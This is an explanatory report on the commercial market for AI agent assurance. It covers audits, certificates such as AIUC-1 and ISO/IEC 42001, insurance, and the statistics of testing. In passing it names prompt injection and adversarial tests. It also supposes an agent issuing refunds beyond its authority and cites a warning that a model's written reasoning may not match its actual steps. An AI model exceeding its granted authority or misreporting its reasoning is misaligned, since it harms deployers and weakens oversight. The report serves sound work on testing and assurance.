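# Commercial Incentives for AI Safety and Audit Products: Contracts, Liability and Insurance

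## What is sold, who buys it and why

AI assurance is the business of checking artificial intelligence systems and vouching for them. Assurance companies sell tests, monitoring tools, management software, audits and certificates, and some insurers now sell cover for the losses that remain. The customers form a supply chain. Model providers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train AI models. Vendors build products on those models and sell them, and deployers, such as banks and hospitals, use the products.

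Much of the newer demand concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, with little or no human approval. An agent may therefore send a mistaken refund before anyone reads the conversation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in trust between companies that sell AI and potential buyers, and cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed adoption because they feared errors. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for agents, so this is partly a seller's account of its own market.

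A company may buy assurance to win customers, to defend itself in court or to get insurance. Each reason gives safety work commercial value in a different way, but none guarantees that the work prevents harm.

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent to a bank. The agent holds 1,000,000 conversations a year, and 1 in every 20,000 contains an error that costs the vendor $4,000. That comes to 50 errors and a loss of $200,000 a year. The vendor can buy an audit, in which someone outside the team responsible for the agent examines it against stated criteria. The audit and the repairs that follow cost $60,000 a year and halve the error rate, saving the vendor $100,000 and leaving it $40,000 ahead. These figures are illustrative.

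### Five kinds of product

| Product | Who usually pays | What the customer receives | What the seller promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming services | Vendor or model provider | Test scores, and a report of the failures that testers provoked | The vendor will find weaknesses before its customers or attackers do |
| Runtime filters and monitors | Vendor or deployer | Software that screens what goes into and out of the agent, blocks some actions and keeps a log | Fewer errors will reach the public, and staff will hear of them sooner |
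| Governance software | Deployer or vendor | A register of the company's AI systems, with risk assessments and records of who approved what | The company can show regulators and customers that it is in control |
| Audits and certificates | Usually the company under examination | An outside examiner's findings and, if they are good enough, a certificate | Customers can rely on the product without inspecting it themselves |
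| AI insurance | Vendor, deployer or model provider | A contract under which an insurer pays specified losses | One bad failure will not sink the company, and safer systems may get better terms |

These categories overlap, and other people divide the market differently. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used only two groups, advice and technical tools. The finer sorting is useful because it separates products that change how the agent behaves from products that change what other people believe about it. For example, a filter can stop a bad refund, but a certificate cannot, because it is only a certifying body's statement that a product or organisation met a standard within a stated scope and at a stated time. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, falls in between because its report prevents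 failures only once somebody makes the repairs. The price of the invented audit therefore includes them.

Testing is the most established of the five. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security services in Britain, and they named penetration testing (a simulated attack on a client's system) more often than any other service. In AI work this often includes red teaming of the model's behaviour. The firms charged £50,000 or more a year per client for 37% of their services and nothing for 35%. The invented vendor's $60,000 is therefore plausible, but the market does not seem to have a typical price. Products for agents already in use were much less established. No more than a handful of firms named any one kind of service for deployment, maintenance and retirement, and many firms described their monitoring as bespoke or experimental.

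Some AI governance tools are flawed enough that a company could fill in every field and end up worse informed. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study which found that more than 38% of the tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures that could themselves lead to harm.

Some sellers combine several products. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported on the launch of AIUC, which offers a standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits against it, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent proves to be. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, compared the standard to SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's security controls that business customers in the United States widely demand. He also compared it to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which lower a driver's car insurance premiums. Kvist, whose company sells all three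 products, forecast at launch that an agent that passes the audit "could get better terms", in Goldman's paraphrase.

### What the bank cannot see

The bank wants a careful vendor but cannot easily tell which vendors are careful. Two agents can give equally fluent demonstrations even if only one vendor screens its agent's output and has staff review risky requests. Trout and colleagues give a similar example, with two voice agents that handle financial advice, and cite an experiment suggesting that such differences are large. Researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from leading AI models of similar age and ability, and the results varied greatly between developers, apparently because they had installed different safeguards.

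A trial run would not help the bank much. If errors fall at random, a bank that tries the hypothetical agent on 1,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of seeing no costly error. With the audited version, which errs half as often, the chance is between 97% and 98%. The bank would need to watch many tens of thousands of conversations to tell the two apart with any confidence, and a trial that large is almost a full deployment.

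A bank that cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one will not pay more for the careful one. The careful vendor keeps whatever it saves by making fewer errors, but it has a strong incentive to spend on the parts of the product that show up in a demonstration. Certificates are meant to help the bank tell the vendors apart, but they work only if they are harder or more expensive for a careless vendor to get.

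The same difficulty recurs further up the supply chain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, investors and insurers need ways to verify the safety claims of the companies that build the most capable models. The paper says that publishing information is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". The vendor in the invented case is one of these outsiders, since it builds on a model it did not help train. Professional auditors also often struggle to get the information they need, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), because the firm under examination guards its commercial secrets, gives priority to shipping the product, or does not know what risks its system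 poses.

### Three gains from the same spending

A vendor's spending on safety can reduce its own losses, bring in sales, and protect outsiders from harm. Sellers of assurance tend to mention all three benefits together, but spending can achieve any one of them without the other two.

A vendor that knows its own error rate does not need pressure from customers, courts or insurers to buy an audit, because preventing errors reduces its own losses. In the invented example, the audit costs $60,000 and each error it prevents saves the vendor $4,000, so it pays for itself once it prevents 15 of the 50 yearly errors.

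Even if the audit prevented no errors, buying it would still make commercial sense for the vendor if the certificate won a contract worth more than $60,000 a year in profit. The sales gain depends on real safety only if customers can tell a demanding certificate from an easy one.

Suppose instead that the contract leaves the vendor with only $1,000 of each $4,000 error, while the bank and its customers absorb the rest. The audit still prevents 25 errors and $100,000 of loss, but it saves the vendor only $25,000 and costs $60,000, so the vendor will not buy it. If the vendor bears less than $2,400 per error ($60,000 divided by 25), it will skip an audit that would have left the vendor, the bank and its customers $40,000 better off in total.

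In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics, the consultancy that produced the British government's market estimates, lists four barriers that hold the market below its potential. They are unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market, failures of coordination and positive externalities, which are benefits to people outside the transaction. A vendor earns nothing by sparing outsiders harm unless it has to pay for the harm it causes. Courts can make it pay by awarding damages, customers by writing the cost into contracts, and insurers by charging more for dangerous products.

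Companies also buy assurance to protect their reputations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) describes market forces as a possibly strong incentive to adopt assurance. The institute reasons, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, that companies want to avoid the embarrassment of an untested system failing, gain customers' trust, and reassure investors that a costly failure is less likely. DSIT likewise found that reputation was a concern for most buyers of assurance. But a company's reputation suffers only from failures that people hear about and care about, and DSIT also found that the public worries about a fairly narrow range of AI risks. If an AI agent overcharged a thousand customers by small amounts and nobody traced the errors to it, the vendor's reputation would not suffer.

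Sellers of AI security services who saw strong interest told DSIT that it came mostly from clients wanting protection against breaches and disruption. Over half of these sellers mentioned regulation, and just under half mentioned contractual obligations. These are sellers' impressions from a small sample. One would also expect self-protection to rank high, because security is the part of safety where the client is most often the victim.

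### The basic terms of insurance

An insurance policyholder pays a premium, usually for a year of cover, to trade a large, uncertain cost for a small, certain one. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, often for all of the year's claims combined, and the policyholder pays anything beyond it. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, and insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI.

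Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's systems, data or operations. Liability cover pays when someone sues the policyholder over harm its product caused them. The bank's agent could cause the first kind of loss by corrupting the vendor's records, and the second by giving a customer ruinous advice.

Two old problems of insurance bear directly on safety. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. If an insurer covered all 50 of the invented vendor's errors in full, for a premium that stayed the same whatever the vendor did, the $100,000 that the audit saves would go to the insurer, and the vendor would be spending $60,000 for nothing. A deductible above $2,400 per error would restore its reason to buy the audit, and so would a large enough cut in premium. (In practice a company insures against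 the rare huge loss more than against a steady trickle of small ones. The trickle keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk customers to buy insurance that low-risk customers find overpriced. For example, two vendors might sell the same product, one audited and expecting $100,000 of losses a year, the other unaudited and expecting $200,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each at least $150,000, before its own costs. The audited vendor may well decide to go without insurance. If it does, the insurer is left with the unaudited vendor, loses money at that price, and raises it. Trout and colleagues think this danger is high by default for AI agents, because an insurer starts out knowing far less about an agent than the company that runs it does.

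The insurer thus begins in the same position as the bank, except that it pays when it guesses wrong. Trout and colleagues argue that the firms that test and audit AI have no financial stake in proportion to the risk they assess, while an insurer has a direct reason to find out which precautions work and to turn away clients who neglect them. Their argument is sound as far as incentives go, but it assumes that the insurer can measure the difference between a careful vendor and a careless one, and that it charges them accordingly.

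### How large the market is, and how good

Britain publishes some of the most detailed official figures. DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with an estimated 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. The total overstates the independent part of the industry, because the largest group, 225 firms, are AI developers, which make the kind of product being examined. Another 182 are diversified firms, 33 are companies that adopted AI and do their assurance in house, and only 84 specialise in assurance. The UK government also cites a figure of 161 UK-based firms, which seems to leave out foreign companies selling into Britain.

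The market is growing from a small base. An official study in 2023 identified 17 specialists. In the narrower field of AI security, DSIT's count of providers rose from 66 in 2025 to 111 in 2026. The forecasts deserve less weight. In November 2024 DSIT expected the assurance market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued. Ten months later the government's figure was £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption fell. The two forecasts rest on different assumptions, and the gap between them suggests that the market's future size is very uncertain.

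Officials know even less about quality, which the UK government called "currently unclear" in its September 2025 roadmap. A bank that cannot judge a vendor may not be able to judge the vendor's auditor either. The usual remedy is accreditation. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, examines whether a certifying body is competent and impartial, and that body then certifies other companies. At the time of the roadmap, none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance were issued by UKAS-accredited organisations.

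The first accreditation specific to AI came soon afterwards. On 17 November 2025 BSI (2025), the British standards organisation, announced that UKAS had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. LRQA, another certifier, has since gained the same accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported in March that a third, ISOQAR, had too. UKAS had said in September 2025 that seven bodies were close to finishing the process and 12 more were going through it. Trout and colleagues write that few if any British assurance firms hold UKAS certification. Some now do, though the number is still small.

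Nineteen candidates is few beside 524 firms, but the comparison is a little unfair because this accreditation is for bodies that issue certificates, and a firm that sells red teaming or filters has much less to apply for. The trade association techUK says in *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* that the field has no agreed list of the skills an assurer needs and no professional body to set standards.

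UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as setting requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation. The bank can learn from an accredited certificate that the vendor has a working procedure for handling its agent's errors, but not whether the agent makes one costly error in 20,000 conversations or one in 2,000.

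## What an audit of an AI agent tests

The bank should learn more about the agent's error rate from an AIUC-1 audit than from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent as well as checks on the company behind it. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. According to a consultancy's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, it has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. A control is a specific precaution, such as a cap on the size of refunds.

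AIUC updates the text of AIUC-1 every quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, whose own customer-service agent holds the certificate. AIUC described the 15 July release in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Some precautions that a bank might take for granted are optional in that release, including human review of high-risk answers and a way for staff to intervene. Two certified agents can therefore have quite different protection, so a bank has to ask which optional controls its vendor adopted.

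### From scope to certificate

Suppose the invented vendor applies for a certificate for its customer-service agent. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor must first decide which of its systems count as agents and which tools and data the audit covers. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, though that advice does not prevent a vendor from starting with the least risky.

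An audit's scope can be narrow. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one product, aIQ Capture. UiPath, which sells automation software, had a suite of products tested and named three of them.

The next stage is collecting the evidence, which the auditors describe differently. Schellman says that AIUC's staff first assess what is missing and help the vendor supply it, and that Schellman joins later, only as an assessor. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says that Sensiba, another auditor, collects the evidence with the vendor and deals with gaps before the tests begin. In both accounts, the outside firm judges the controls. Sensiba (2026) says that its auditors review production code, configuration and logs, which should show them whether a written policy has any effect on the running software. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers the same half of the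 work, the audit of operational controls.

AIUC gives the FSB the example of an agent that attempts a refund it has no authority to make, which fits the bank well. The auditor would look for a configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools (control D003.1), caps on the number or value of transactions (D003.2) and a log of each tool call (D003.3). The vendor may also require human approval for sensitive actions (D003.4), a supplemental control. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority (D004.1).

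The records matter because an agent's own explanation of its actions may be wrong. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but AIUC warns that this text may not match the steps the model took. It recommends that banks keep "execution records", such as the agent's inputs, the tools it used, the permissions it exercised and the results. An investigator can use these to reconstruct how a bad refund happened without relying on the agent's explanation.

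AIUC runs the technical tests. Schellman lists tests for invented answers, data leaks, unsafe tool use, harmful output and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds tests that matter for customer service, such as those for angry replies, high-risk advice and answers outside the agent's scope. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that has an insurance policy for its agents, mentions safeguards against outsiders who probe the system or copy its output in bulk in its own *What is AIUC-1*.

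The number of tests varies. Schellman (2026) described thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents when it announced its role. UiPath reported more than 2,000 tests for its suite, and KPMG reported a little over 900 for its one product. A count means little unless we know what the tests covered, since an auditor may learn more from 900 attempts at 30 kinds of attack than from 2,000 rewordings of one attack.

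The vendor then fixes the failures the tests found. In Sensiba's procedure this happens before certification, so the certificate describes the repaired agent. This is mostly good, but if the vendor adjusts the agent until it passes a particular set of prompts, a clean retest on those prompts partly measures how well the vendor fitted the agent to them. The bank learns more if the report also gives the original failures, their severity, and whether the retest used new prompts.

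The auditor sends its final report to AIUC, which reviews the material and decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

AIUC also decides who may audit. It gave Sensiba provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and watched it audit Cresta, a customer-service AI company. Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November. Zeltser notes that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, by contrast governs SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had become partners on a certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

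After that, the vendor undergoes technical tests at least every quarter. To keep the certificate, it also needs a new review of its controls every year.

### One risk under four standards

An AI model sometimes states something false as fact, which is called a hallucination. The bank's agent might tell a customer that the bank waives a fee when it does not. Four well-known standards and frameworks deal with this risk in different ways.

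| Standard or framework | What it examines | What it asks for on invented answers | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | Safeguards, and outside tests at least every three months | A certificate, renewed yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | A working process for assessing and handling the risk | A certificate, valid for three years |
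| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, because it is guidance | That the company identify, measure and manage the risk | Whatever the company chooses to show |
| STAR for AI | The company's controls | Controls and assessments that cover the risk | An entry in a public registry |

AIUC-1 is the most specific. The July release lists safeguards that tie answers to reliable source material (D001.1), provide citations (D001.2) and use labels to tell the user when the agent is uncertain (D001.3). Requirement D002 makes outside tests mandatory at least every three months for agents that produce text or speech, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy. The vendor must keep a report of the results and records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The bank should read that report to find out what counted as a pass, because an agent that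 invents one answer in 200 might meet one vendor's criteria and fail another's.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how the company manages AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a first stage that reviews the management system's documents and design, and a second that assesses how well the system works in practice. Surveillance audits follow each year. For the false fee waiver, the auditor would check that the vendor had recognised the risk, made somebody responsible for it and acted on complaints, but would not need to ask the agent about fees. ISO's advantage is that accreditation services hold certification bodies to a set of rules. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises these as adding AI-specific requirements to the general rules for such bodies.

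The framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A vendor that follows it would identify false statements about fees as a risk of this product, find a way to measure them, decide what to do and put someone in charge. Zeltser notes that the framework has no direct path to certification. If a vendor tells the bank that it "follows NIST", the bank has only the vendor's word unless it asks for the measurements.

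STAR for AI is based on a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that runs a public registry of the security controls at cloud and AI companies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to verify that a model provider assesses risks such as bias and poor robustness, and to determine whether it has made technical audits, such as red teaming, a formal routine. The auditor checks that someone tests for failures, rather than only that a policy exists, but does not run the tests. The registry also displays other certificates. It already accepted ISO/IEC 42001, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 mark. The alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its acceptance of the mark is not an independent endorsement.

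Few people without a stake have compared these standards. The main published comparison is in the paper by Trout and colleagues, and four of its 37 authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. Other comparisons come from firms that audit against AIUC-1 or sell AI security. For example, *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security firm Mindgard, has a chart in which only AIUC-1 combines a list of controls, built-in adversarial tests, independent certification and quarterly updates. The chart seems accurate, since Zeltser gives much the same account, but a chart with other columns, such as accreditation by a body that did not write the standard, could favour ISO.

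Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a vendor holds both certificates, since one covers the agent and the other covers the management around it. He also advises them to look closely at the safety and society parts of AIUC-1, where some controls call for judgement and documents alone can satisfy the requirement.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run 5,000 conversations, drawn at random from the kinds the bank's customers have, and the agent makes no costly errors. The testers would still learn surprisingly little about rare errors, even though this is a better test than most vendors could offer.

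If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^5,000. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became a fluke, meaning something that happens less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (The shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests works for any long run without failures.)

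At a failure rate of 0.06%, the invented agent would fail 600 times in its 1,000,000 conversations a year, which would cost $2.4 million at the illustrative $4,000 per failure. An agent could therefore get the clean result and still make 12 times as many errors as the unaudited one, which makes 50 a year.

Nor does it help the bank much in choosing between a careful vendor and a careless one:

| True error rate | Errors in a million conversations | Chance of passing 5,000 tests without failure |
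|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 1 in 20,000 (unaudited agent) | 50 | About 78% |
| 1 in 40,000 (audited agent) | 25 | About 88% |

If the bank initially thought it equally likely that the agent was the audited or the unaudited one, a clean result should raise its probability that the agent is the audited one only from 50% to 53%. The test is good at catching bad agents. As the first row shows, an agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations would almost certainly fail at least once in 5,000 tests. The tests would therefore help a bank a lot if the market were full of such agents, but very little if it were choosing between two fairly good ones.

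More tests help, but to exclude a rate of 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 60,000 conversations without a failure. Even the audited agent would probably fail that test. At one error in 40,000, it would average 1.5 errors over 60,000 conversations and make none only about 22% of the time. A fairer test would allow a few failures. For example, the testers could run about 390,000 conversations and pass any agent with 12 or fewer failures. The unaudited agent would then pass about 5% of the time and the audited one about 80%.

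These calculations also assume that the testers notice every failure. Software can hold 390,000 conversations cheaply, but a person or program must judge whether each answer was wrong, and a false statement about a fee can sound just like a true one. If the graders miss half of the errors, the upper bound from 5,000 tests with no detected failures doubles to 1,200 failures per million conversations.

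Once the agent is in use, the vendor could estimate its rate of rare errors from complaints, reversed refunds and reviews of a random sample of logs. This estimate would probably be better than one from any test before launch, since an agent that handles a million conversations a year reaches 390,000 in less than five months. This does not help the first customer, but a later customer could reasonably ask for the incident record along with the certificate. AIUC's suggestions to the FSB include incidents, near misses and monitoring results in the evidence that a bank might collect.

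### What attacks reveal

The upper bound of 3/5,000 applies only to a random sample of ordinary conversations, whereas testers choose adversarial tests because they expect them to cause failures. An agent that fails 20 of 1,000 attacks will not necessarily fail 2% of customers, most of whom want to know their balance. If it withstands all 1,000, the bank still cannot use 3/1,000 as an upper bound on its failure rate with customers, because the agent may misread an ordinary question about overdrafts that no attacker would ask.

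To estimate yearly losses from attack results, the vendor would need to know how often attacks happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 of the invented agent's conversations, or 100 a year, contains an attempt to manipulate it, and that 5% of these attempts succeed. Attacks then cause five of the 50 yearly errors. If repairs cut the success rate to 1%, they prevent four errors and save $16,000. The invented audit prevents 25 errors, so most of its benefit would have to come from reducing ordinary mistakes.

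But attackers do not keep to a fixed rate. Someone who finds a phrase that produces an unearned refund can reuse it and tell others, so the 100 attempts a year might become 10,000 in a week. One successful attack in testing therefore deserves attention even if 999 others failed. It proves that the weakness exists and often shows the engineers where it is. It may also show how much damage is possible, for example whether the agent stopped at $50 or would have refunded $50,000.

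Adversarial tests are therefore best read as a search for weaknesses. Finding none is stronger evidence when the testers are skilled, had plenty of time and tried many different methods, so a bank should ask about those things before it asks for the percentage passed. Even a very good search shows only that these testers, using these methods, did not find a weakness. New methods appear all the time, which is the best argument for repeating the tests every quarter with fresh material.

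### How a certificate goes stale

A certificate describes an agent as it was when the testers examined it. The vendor may have changed the agent since then, and the bank may be using it in a way the testers never saw.

The second problem can exist from the first day. A vendor might certify its agent in a standard set-up, and the bank might then connect the agent to internal documents and customer records and let it move money. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish this either. AIUC disclosed that it has a commercial interest in more assessments, but its point is sound. An agent that refused every improper refund in testing may have had a $100 limit there but a $5,000 limit at the bank.

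Zeltser suggests that buyers identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report identifies the scope only as "the agent", the certificate probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

An agent can change after its audit. In its submission, AIUC says a bank should reassess a system after changes such as a new model or model version, new instructions or safety settings, new data sources, new tools, wider permissions, higher transaction limits, or a move into a new country or group of customers. A new kind of attack can also be a reason to reassess an agent that has not changed. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts if the bank can show that the rest is unchanged. These are proposals for banks, but AIUC-1 itself requires the vendor to keep a policy and records for approving changes (E004.1), so the first person to judge whether a change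 matters usually works for the vendor.

Model updates are the hardest case because the vendor does not control them fully. A new version of the underlying model may be better on average and still worse at one task that the bank cares about. Suppose an update arrives the day after a quarterly test and raises the invented agent's error rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. Before the next test the agent holds about 250,000 conversations and makes 125 costly errors, a loss of $500,000. Without the update, the loss for the quarter would have been about $50,000. (These figures are illustrative too.)

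If the next quarterly test used 5,000 representative conversations, it would have about a 92% chance of catching a change that large. But if an update only doubled the error rate, to 1 in 10,000, the test would find no failures about 61% of the time. The vendor can combine its quarterly results only if the agent stayed the same all year. In that case, four tests of 5,000 conversations with no failures would lower the upper bound to 150 failures per million.

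New tools can make old results irrelevant even faster. If the vendor lets the agent close accounts, its clean record on refunds provides almost no evidence about whether it will close the wrong one. The error rate per conversation might not change, while the cost of an error rises from $4,000 to something much larger.

Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear on a similar timescale. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold over the one-year life of an AIUC-1 certificate and about 500-fold over the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system, though, which should go out of date more slowly than the software it manages.

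AIUC-1 shortens the gap with quarterly tests, but the bank may not see the results unless it asks. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to request evidence from the latest retest. The bank's contract could also require the vendor to announce any change of model, tools or permissions before it takes effect, and to rerun the relevant tests.

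## How test results and certificates win contracts

A bank that wants the right to be told about model changes has to get it into the contract before signing. By then it has usually checked the vendor in several other ways, and a certificate helps more with some of those checks than with others.

### From questionnaire to signature

A corporate purchase usually starts with a security questionnaire. The bank asks the invented vendor where it stores customer data, who can read the conversations, which model the agent runs on and what happens after a mistake. The vendor writes the answers itself, so the bank mostly gets the vendor's own claims. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes how this worked before SOC 2. Suppliers sent customers lists of controls and answers to common questions, but had no shared criteria for whether a description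 was adequate or a control was well designed. An audit shortens this stage because the vendor can attach a report in which an outsider has checked many of the answers.

The bank then asks for certificates and audit reports. No law requires SOC 2, but large financial, healthcare and technology companies commonly demand a Type 2 report before they approve a vendor, according to Secure Controls Framework's *Do I need SOC 2 to sell to enterprise customers?* A Type 1 report covers how well a company designed its controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. The bank may reject a vendor without the right report before evaluating its agent.

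The bank then runs its own tests. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers and devoted an issue to AIUC, lists what a start-up selling AI customer support to large companies has to get through: custom tests, red teaming by outside firms, legal and policy reviews, and internal security approvals. An audit can shorten the testing. If the auditor's team has already tried hundreds of prompt injections, the bank's testers can read the results and spend their time on the bank's own refund limits and account rules. But if the bank skips its tests because the vendor has a certificate, perhaps nobody will have examined the agent in the set-up customers will use.

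The lawyers then negotiate warranties and a liability cap. A warranty is a promise in the contract that something is true, for example that the agent cannot issue a refund above $100. The cap is the most the vendor will have to pay if things go wrong. A vendor may offer its certificate as a reason for the bank to accept a low cap, and the bank should be wary of that trade. Suppose they agree on $100,000 a year. On the illustrative figures, the unaudited agent causes about $200,000 of losses a year and the audited one about $100,000, so the vendor pays close to the cap either way. The audit saves the vendor only about $8,000 a year on average, from years in which the audited agent makes fewer than 25 errors and losses fall below the cap. The bank gets the other $92,000 of the reduction in losses. Once the vendor has the contract, its main reason to keep paying $60,000 for the audit is the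 hope of another sale.

Finally, the bank's security, legal and purchasing staff approve the deal. A certificate is probably very persuasive to them, because if the agent later fails, the employee who approved it can use the certificate to show that the decision was reasonable at the time, even if the certificate didn't protect the bank.

### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

AI certifiers hope to repeat the success of SOC 2, which grew out of an older report that buyers had misused. Auditors produced that older report under SAS 70, a standard the AICPA issued in 1992 for reporting on a supplier's controls where they could affect its customers' financial statements. A company that outsourced its payroll, for instance, needed to know that the payroll firm's figures were reliable. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies needed evidence that their suppliers' controls worked,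 and SAS 70 became the usual way to get it.

According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, customers then began to ask for SAS 70 reports as proof of security, although the supplier chose which controls to include and the auditor looked only at those. By the late 2000s suppliers were advertising themselves as "SAS 70 certified", though SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a security standard. The research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and harmful".

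SOC 2 fixed some of this by giving auditors common criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and by requiring the supplier's management to put its claims in writing. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also describes the tests and their results. The AICPA foresaw that people might misread such a report. Journal of Accountancy told accountants to restrict each SOC 2 report to named users who knew enough to understand it. Companies that wanted a seal for their website could buy a shorter report, SOC 3, which would often have too little detail for a customer with serious questions.

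Many buyers came to treat a SOC 2 report as a seal of approval. Cloud software spread, and companies such as Vanta and Drata sold tools that automated much of the compliance work, so small firms could afford it. The report became a routine item in questionnaires and requests for proposals. According to Zeltser, just having one no longer distinguishes a company that sells software to large businesses. Why You Should Join still puts the cost of the audit at $20,000 to $60,000, and a company often has to repeat it every year.

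AI certifiers have copied how SOC 2 works as well as drawing on its name recognition. As with SOC 2, an AIUC-1 vendor picks its own auditor and can show one report to many customers. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. Because AIUC tests the agent itself, AIUC-1 should be harder than SOC 2 to pass on paperwork alone.

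Certifiers also hope that buyers will come to require their certificates. The newsletter Why You Should Join, while promoting AIUC, predicts that once one chatbot company uses AIUC-1 certification to win a prominent contract, its competitors may have to get certified or drop out of consideration. Asplund (2026), in *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, expects something similar for ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft, Anthropic, the consultancy BCG and UiPath have been getting certified, and Asplund argues that this puts pressure on their suppliers to follow.

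### When a certificate separates careful vendors from careless ones

The bank's trouble in telling vendors apart is a well-known economic problem, which George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained with used cars. Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a bad one, half the cars are good, and only the sellers know which. Buyers will offer about $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 will keep it, so more of the cars left on sale are bad, and offers fall towards $4,000. Careful AI vendors face similar pressure to drop their precautions or leave the market.

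Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a degree can show employers that an applicant is able when they can't observe ability directly. If a degree takes able people less effort than it takes everyone else, employers can pay graduates just enough extra that only able people find the degree worthwhile. This would work even if the students learned nothing useful.

A certificate can also distinguish careful vendors from careless ones if it is worth more than a careful vendor pays to get it but less than a careless one would have to pay. Suppose the bank will sign only with a certified vendor, and the contract is worth $150,000 a year before the cost of certification. Passing an honest audit costs a careful vendor $60,000 and a careless one $200,000, because the auditor finds much more for the careless vendor to fix. A lax auditor may also sell the same certificate to anyone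 for $20,000. These figures are illustrative and, for now, leave out what a vendor saves by making fewer errors.

| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an honest pass | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly gain with an honest pass | $90,000 | −$50,000 |
| Cost of the lax auditor's badge | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly gain with the lax badge | $130,000 | $130,000 |

If every auditor is honest and the contract is worth between $60,000 and $200,000, only the careful vendor buys the certificate, so the bank can safely treat certified vendors as careful. Neither vendor would buy it for a smaller contract, and both would for a larger one.

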